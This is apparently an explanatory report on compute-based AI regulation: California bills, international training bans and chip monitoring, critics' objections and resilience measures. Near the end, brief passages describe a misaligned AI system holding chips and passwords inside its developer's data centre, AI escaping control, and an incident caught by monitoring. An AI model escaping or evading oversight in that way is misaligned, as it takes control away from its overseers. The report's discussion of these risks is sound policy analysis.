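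Enforcement is another weakness. Independent checks on the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations, and might pass some of its research to start-ups the bill does not cover. The penalties could still be large, up to the greater of $1 million or an unspecified percentage of global revenue per violation per day.

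Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but would not have a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He changed his mind because he thinks AI could be improving itself without human help within a year. Legislators will consider the bill in a session that begins on 4 January 2027, so the April start date looks very ambitious. They will also consider AB 1, which would lower the SB 53 threshold to 10^25 FLOP, and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as part of the same package.

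A California law would not bind developers in China. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil and fewer new methods to steal. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but open-weight models trail by only six or seven months at hacking, so a year's delay in America might let Chinese developers catch up and stop depending on American work.

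### International bans above a threshold

The strongest kind of limit is an agreement between states not to train any model above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four leave the threshold open. The four that set one, all from 2025, are by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Aaron Scher and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre.

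| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring of training above | Ban on clusters faster than | Licensing or monitoring of clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
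| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The limits in these bans differ by a factor of 1,000. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have outlawed the training of Kimi K2.5, which took nearly six times as much, while a limit of 10^27 would have allowed that model and most of the year's Claude models. Scher and colleagues would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, because developers could otherwise keep improving the models they already had.

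Limiting the speed of clusters makes a ban on large training runs harder to break. Even at full speed, a cluster of 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run. A threshold of 16 H100s works the same way. Sixteen chips deliver about 6.4×10^15 useful FLOP/s, so they would take five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues can therefore reasonably exempt anyone with fewer chips.

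But inspectors would struggle to find an undeclared cluster anywhere near that small. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring the chips that governments know about, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. As thresholds fall, they expect finding hidden chips to fail first. The other two would remain workable because inspectors can cut the power to a known site and only a few factories make new chips. If states tracked every new chip from the day of an agreement, inspectors would have to search only for chips already sold. At 2.5-fold growth a year, waiting one more year would raise the number of those chips from about 20 million H100-equivalents to 50 million.

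The monitoring tools are also at very different stages of development. Cloud companies already record who uses which chips and for how long, according to Ansari. Software can recognise training jobs with 95 per cent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it on jobs that people are trying to disguise. A tamper-proof meter inside each chip would suit a treaty between rivals much better, but Ansari cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop one and another four years to get enough into use. Barnett suggests that without such tools, rival states could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, though both would then lose the use of their existing AI.

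### Why training is easier to control than use

A ban on training would still allow most uses of AI. Barnett's plan, based on Scher and colleagues' proposal, would let people keep using existing models, provided none of them was catastrophically dangerous. Inspectors would monitor the largest clusters, and a prohibited run would occupy one of these for weeks or months. If inspectors caught the run partway through, there would be no finished model to misuse.

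Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control every computer that can run it, which means watching far more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100s. Even a single server with eight H100s may be able to run such a model, and the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could fill the equivalent of 2.5 million such servers.

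Training also routinely produces copies of a model, because developers run many instances on different chips and save the model's parameters at intervals. This makes it even harder to prove that a model is gone. However, if a model is dangerous only when it uses a huge amount of inference compute, inspectors might catch it in the large data centres they already monitor.

Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help build a model that could, or be modified to do either. This definition is broad, and some models may already meet it. If Larsen and colleagues are right that existing pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers, banning large new training runs would not be enough, and governments would also have to monitor how developers use the models they already have.

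### How the limits could stop working

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining AI. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The reversible ones are mostly political. For example, states that refuse inspections could change their minds, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they let each other monitor nuclear sites.

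Untracked chips are among the difficult cases. Smuggling adds to their number, and governments could too, by stockpiling chips before a ban or refusing to let inspectors into military data centres. Distributed training would make small hidden clusters more useful.

Progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method. Barnett thinks restraining AI for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research as well as on chips. Officials could regularly interview researchers about their work, and a secret programme might struggle to recruit unnoticed because so few people can advance the frontier. Monitoring researchers would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves, which is another reason Barnett wants governments to act before then.

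Creating or releasing a dangerous model is also almost impossible to reverse. Barnett expects no clear warning before a point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and nobody knows before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He therefore recommends tracking chips now, even if governments never ban anything.

He also wants chip makers to sell less to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead. This would make a future limit easier to enforce, but it would leave even more of the world's compute with a few companies, and one of them could help someone seize power.

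### How long would a ban hold?

Suppose states ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP just before anyone builds a dangerous model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train. The ban works until better methods cut that requirement a hundredfold, when a developer could train the model legally. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s, which deliver about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year, would need a 500-fold reduction to train it in that time.

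| Fall in compute needed per year | Until a legal run is enough | Until a year on 16 H100s is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times, if research restrictions work well | 6.6 years | 9.0 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

The twofold rate is only an illustration, because nobody has tried to restrict AI research in this way. A ban on large runs might slow progress if many of the best methods show their value only at large scale. Governments could also lower the threshold each year, but they would eventually have to monitor clusters so small that inspectors could no longer find hidden ones.

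A ban on these terms would delay a dangerous capability by between one and seven years. For biological weapons and hacking, the value of the delay depends on what defenders do with it. Seven years could be enough to replace much of the vulnerable equipment, while one year would mainly allow them to repair software. A delay could prevent a takeover if researchers used it to find a reliable way to control advanced AI. Otherwise, the same danger would return when the ban failed, possibly with many more people able to build such a system.

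A ban could do more than delay the dangers that come from one group's lead. While the leaders were held at the legal limit, their rivals could catch up, and nobody would have exclusive access to much stronger AI. But the ban would also make cheating more rewarding. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do about 1.3×10^26 FLOP of training in a year, over 100 times the legal limit of 10^24. Its owner might then have the most powerful AI in the world, whereas without a ban the same site would leave them far behind the largest companies.

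## Why do critics resist regulation based on computing power, and what do they propose instead?

Critics of compute rules now have specific bills to oppose. California's legislators will take up SB 27 in January 2027, and Anthropic has drafted a bill for Congress. Some critics think small developers could not afford to comply. Others fear that only a few companies and governments would have the strongest AI. A third group worries about AI misuse but expects limits on large data centres to miss most of it, and would rather make society harder to harm.

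### Sacks and the cost to small developers

David Sacks, a technology investor who served as President Trump's AI czar, has been the most prominent defender of small developers in this debate. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture happens when an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves.

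A year later, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's bill, which treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine these models and their developers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge to block the model.

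Sacks replied the next day that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he complained on 30 November that the threshold is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that large laboratories could afford compliance much more easily than small ones.

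Fixed costs do favour large firms. Suppose tests, reports and outside evaluators cost a developer $10 million a year. Anthropic spends that much on computing every two or three hours. A start-up pays $14 million to $42 million to rent the compute for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so the same $10 million would add roughly 24% to 71% to the cost of the run.

Supporters reply that compute thresholds exist to spare small developers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, points out that a law based only on dangerous capabilities would require testing every new model to find out which ones had them. Few start-ups could pay for that. Under a compute threshold, nearly all of them would know in advance that the law requires nothing of them.

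That argument assumed a threshold that rises slowly over time, so that it covers only a handful of companies. Anthropic instead wants to lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, so it relies on a second test to protect small firms. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) would cover a developer above that threshold only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company's spokesperson told reporters that the draft bill represents the framework's proposals, so the bill presumably keeps this test.

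If it does, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration for now. But Sacks said "eventually", which makes the claim harder to dismiss, because the revenue limit would rise with inflation but not with the AI industry, so the number of companies above it would probably grow. To address this, Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria every year. LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees that thresholds need updating, because they can come to cover too many models or too few, but warns that legislators tend to leave out a way to update them.

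Sacks's factor of 100 is also too high for most of the year's Claude models if, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed four days later, they took no more than 10^26 FLOP. The proposed threshold would then be at most ten times below them. Sacks's figure may be more accurate for the largest runs. Vladimir Nesov guesses, in the discussion that backslashN began, that the pretraining run Anthropic has postponed to January will take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

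McCandlish also claims that the lower threshold would affect Anthropic more than most other developers because Anthropic trains its models more efficiently, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. If one company used 2×10^26 FLOP to train a model and another used 5×10^25 to train an equally capable one, California's threshold would cover only the first model. Lowering it to 10^25 would add the second, so the new duties would fall on the more efficient company. McCandlish admits that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures. If he is right, the proposal would be a poor way to burden Anthropic's large rivals. But Sacks's complaint is about which companies can afford the paperwork, and the revenue and spending test addresses that better than McCandlish's argument about which models are covered.

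In August, Sacks mocked Anthropic's proposals as a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but some of the most heavily regulated industries, such as airliner manufacturing, have very few firms, which is the outcome Sacks worries about.

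### Safety advocates who distrust the same bill

Many safety advocates also dislike Anthropic's draft because they think it is too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they compare it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let a court block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

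The draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves and take payment from the laboratories they examine. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The omission is a little surprising because Anthropic's own framework had warned of "evaluator shopping" four months earlier. It suggested that the government explore licences for evaluators, rate the evaluators, and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also said Congress should override state laws only if it passed something at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill about state laws, which it said was "not precise enough".

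Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because a law can be too weak to stop a dangerous model and still cost a small company a lot of money. Both are also suspicious of companies that write their own rules. Noah (2026), writing from the political left in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI either.

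Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants product liability lawsuits, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI companies. Liability needs no computing power threshold, and a small developer pays only if its product hurts somebody. The European Union's strict product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026, so there will soon be some evidence from Europe on how well liability works.

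Liability is much less convincing as a remedy for catastrophes, because courts act after the harm and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. If someone misused a downloaded model, the victims might find that this person had no money and that the developer was in another country. Sacks thinks fears of catastrophe are overblown, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that "this is becoming a panic". His preference for liability makes much more sense if he is right.

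### Who would be left with the strongest AI?

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave an early and influential version of the argument about power in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to researchers who had suggested licences for developing frontier models. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen. Its maker cannot know what people will do with it, so cannot guarantee that nobody will use it for harm. The only way to guarantee that, he argued, is to keep the full model from the public, which gives the companies that built it and the governments that supervise them a power that nobody else can match or check.

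The argument that licensing concentrates power gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous. If models stay fairly weak, it matters little who has them, and there is little reason for licences. If they become powerful enough to threaten civilisation, a licensing system would put that power in very few hands. Anyone who supports strict limits because AI may become overwhelmingly powerful has to explain why a small group could be trusted with it. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, accepts many of the risks that worry supporters of regulation but also warns that too much regulation could entrench some actors and values at the expense of others.

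A small group might also use exclusive access to the strongest AI to seize a state, so Howard's concern overlaps with Forethought's concern about coups. But a few American companies came to own most of the world's AI compute under very light rules, so regulation did not cause that concentration. Open models do little to change it, because most people can run only a few copies at best. These models give many people the same help with advice, programming or hacking that the leaders had some months before, but they don't give anyone the compute to run as many copies as the leaders can.

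The objection also applies to some rules far more than others. An international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would leave the public dependent on older models, whereas California's SB 53 lets anyone publish a model. If anything, the law's reporting requirements slightly reduce the power of large developers, because outsiders learn what the companies have built.

Others have since added economic and national arguments to Howard's. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, began campaigning in 2025 for American laboratories to publish stronger ones, so that the world's researchers and companies would not have to depend on Chinese models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged open-weight models, partly because they could become a global standard. Sacks has argued that small, specialised models put pressure on the leading companies because they are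 cheaper and faster. Kembery adds that people can run small models on their own devices, which keeps private data away from cloud companies.

Giving up these benefits would be a real loss, but nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous. Open-weight advocates also depend on companies with thousands of chips, and those companies could stop publishing models at any time. A public laboratory with its own large cluster would be a more reliable source of open models, though it would cost a government a lot of money.

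### The right to compute

In April 2025, Montana became the first American state to write some of this thinking into law. Its Right to Compute Act requires any state or local restriction on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the strictest test that American courts apply, which they use for many limits on free speech. But the Act also requires anyone who puts AI in control of critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has offered a version of the Act to other states, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution.

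Montana's right-to-compute law probably has little immediate effect on frontier AI. The leading developers are based in other states, the law does not bind California or Congress, and a duty to report a training run may not count as a restriction on using a computer. A cap on research compute, like the one in SB 27, would be easier to challenge under such a law. A court applying Montana's test would surely accept that preventing a mass-casualty attack is a compelling interest, but it would also have to ask whether the cap was narrow and necessary. A company could then point to dangerous models that fall below the threshold, using doubts about whether compute rules work as a legal argument against them.

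### Dangers below the threshold

Kembery argues that most AI regulation assumes a "Big Compute" world, in which dangerous models are large, expensive and easy to find. He lists five ways this could change. Models could become small, or hidden from regulators. Developers could augment existing models with tools and extra reasoning, spread training across many places, or publish their models' parameters. Each of these weakens a threshold based on computing power, and together they weaken it a lot. For example, regulators may never notice a small model that is trained on scattered chips and then published.

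Kembery cites a CNAS projection that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. If the compute needed is falling tenfold a year, as now seems likely, a 1,000-fold drop takes only three years. McCandlish's disclosure made the problem look more urgent. backslashN points out that Plan A, a proposed international agreement, would let developers publish their better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough. Another commenter concludes that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

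Nesov replies that much depends on which models are dangerous. Suppose Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. A developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. Needing this much compute would delay developers somewhat, though not for long if methods keep improving at this rate.

A government could lower its thresholds to keep up, but it would soon be watching ordinary computers. Puri compared workloads and found that a limit low enough to stop a propaganda campaign would also stop a biologist from predicting protein structures. A rule for single servers would have to cover millions of them, and a rule for gaming cards would cover computers in people's homes. Officials could enforce that rule only by monitoring what people did on their own machines, which many critics would consider more dangerous than most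 of the misuse it prevented.

Supporters of compute rules mostly accept this, but think a rule that covers only very large clusters is still useful against takeover and runaway AI research, even if it doesn't affect fraudsters. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not just the size of a single training run. He blames the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, though California's narrow definition of a reportable incident would probably have excluded it anyway.

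### Making society harder to harm

For misuse that needs little compute, the main alternative is to assume that attackers will get capable AI and to prepare for that. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think "nonproliferation", their term for trying to limit who has powerful AI, makes society fragile because a country that relies on it has no other protection once someone leaks, steals or reproduces a model. They prefer resilience, which means reducing the harm people can do with AI whether or not anyone controls access to it.

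Phishing is their clearest example. Nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so refusing it would block honest users too. But an email provider can see that the sender is new and has written to thousands of strangers, a browser can warn about the link, and a bank can delay an unusual payment. None of these defences depends on which model wrote the message or how much compute it took to train.

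Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, reaches a similar conclusion in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She calls the diffusion lag an "adaptation buffer", and thinks governments should use it to strengthen defences instead of trying to make it last for ever, which would require increasingly authoritarian controls.

Anthropic's framework has one of the more detailed lists of proposed measures. For biology, it calls for makers of synthetic DNA and of benchtop DNA printers to screen every order for hazardous sequences and verify the customer's identity. It also proposes disease surveillance that can detect unknown pathogens, stockpiles of reusable respirators, cleaner indoor air and research on antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. For computer security, it proposes phishing-resistant logins, binding schedules for installing security patches,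 engineers on loan to water utilities and regional hospitals, and a reserve of spare parts for electricity grids.

Many of these take longer than the lag allows. The table gives rough judgements for a lag of about six months.

| Defence | Harm it makes harder | Can defenders finish within six months? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known software flaw | Break-ins | Yes, if users install the repair |
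| Phishing-resistant logins | Fraud and stolen passwords | Yes in one company, no across a whole economy |
| Updating the software that screens DNA orders | Biological weapons | Probably |
| Making every DNA supplier use it | Biological weapons | No, because it needs new laws in many countries |
| Replacing old equipment in power stations and hospitals | Attacks on essential services | No |
| Disease surveillance and stockpiles | Pandemics of any origin | No |

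A government that waits for a dangerous model before it starts preparing will therefore have time only for the quick measures. Anthropic makes the same point, and argues that many of the slower ones are worth having however AI develops, since respirators, for example, also protect against natural pandemics.

Defenders also can't use the lag unless they know it has begun, and a developer may have a new capability for months before outsiders hear of it. Defenders would know when to hurry if laws required large developers to test their models and report the results. Compute thresholds can identify those developers, so resilience and regulation are less opposed than some of the critics suggest.

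### Are defences keeping pace?

The evidence is mixed, and the best of it concerns fraud. According to the FBI, reported losses from business email fraud fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, from $2.9 billion to $2.8 billion, while good writing tools became available to everyone. Reported losses from all internet crime rose by a third over the same period, to $16.6 billion. Neither figure shows how much of the change AI caused, and both predate today's much better voice cloning and agents. Still, email fraud did not surge, as one might have expected, when persuasive emails became easy to write.

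Screening of DNA orders had serious gaps. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers asked 38 suppliers for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 sent them. A 2025 paper in *Science*, led by Microsoft researchers, showed that AI could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The researchers gave defenders a head start by working with the software's makers on an update before publishing. The updated software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work, but it doesn't help if a supplier ignores its screening software or has none.

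In computer security, attackers and defenders have both become much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor note that earlier bug-finding programs helped defenders because developers could run them before releasing their software. AI should help in the same way with new software from well-funded companies, but much less with repairs to software already in use, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Anthropic expects AI to find more flaws than the current system can absorb, so its framework proposes public agencies that can handle 10 to 100 times the present number of reported flaws and deal with each one in under a week. Defenders seem to be finding flaws faster than attackers, but attackers may exploit those flaws before defenders install repairs, especially at small utilities and hospitals that have nobody to install them.

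### What better defences would not stop

Resilience is a defence against attackers, and several of the worst scenarios don't involve an attacker in the usual sense. Better security would hinder an escaped AI system, but it would do far less against a misaligned one that already has chips and passwords inside its developer's data centre. Anthropic concedes that the resilience agenda is less mature for loss of control and automated research than for biology and hacking. Its suggestions, such as the capacity to detect and shut down AI systems acting outside their developers' control, are still only research directions.

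AI research that speeds itself up would also shorten the preparation time that Toner's approach depends on. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lag would cover as much progress as five years does now.

In a coup or a programme of mass surveillance, the danger comes from the people who would normally run the defences. A national cybersecurity agency, for example, cannot protect citizens from the president it reports to. The relevant protections are courts, a free press and rival companies with good models of their own, so Howard's argument for spreading access widely is stronger here than for biological weapons. Defences against attackers also don't help when people gradually hand their economic and political roles to AI because it is cheaper, since there is no attacker to keep out.

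Narayanan and Kapoor are not very worried by these gaps, because they doubt that a superintelligence will escape human control. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and think companies can control it with familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and narrow permissions. The Hugging Face incident gives their view some support, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm before the break-in. But OpenAI was not running its monitoring program on those tests. These methods work only if companies use them, and a company that is short of chips and racing its rivals has reasons not to.
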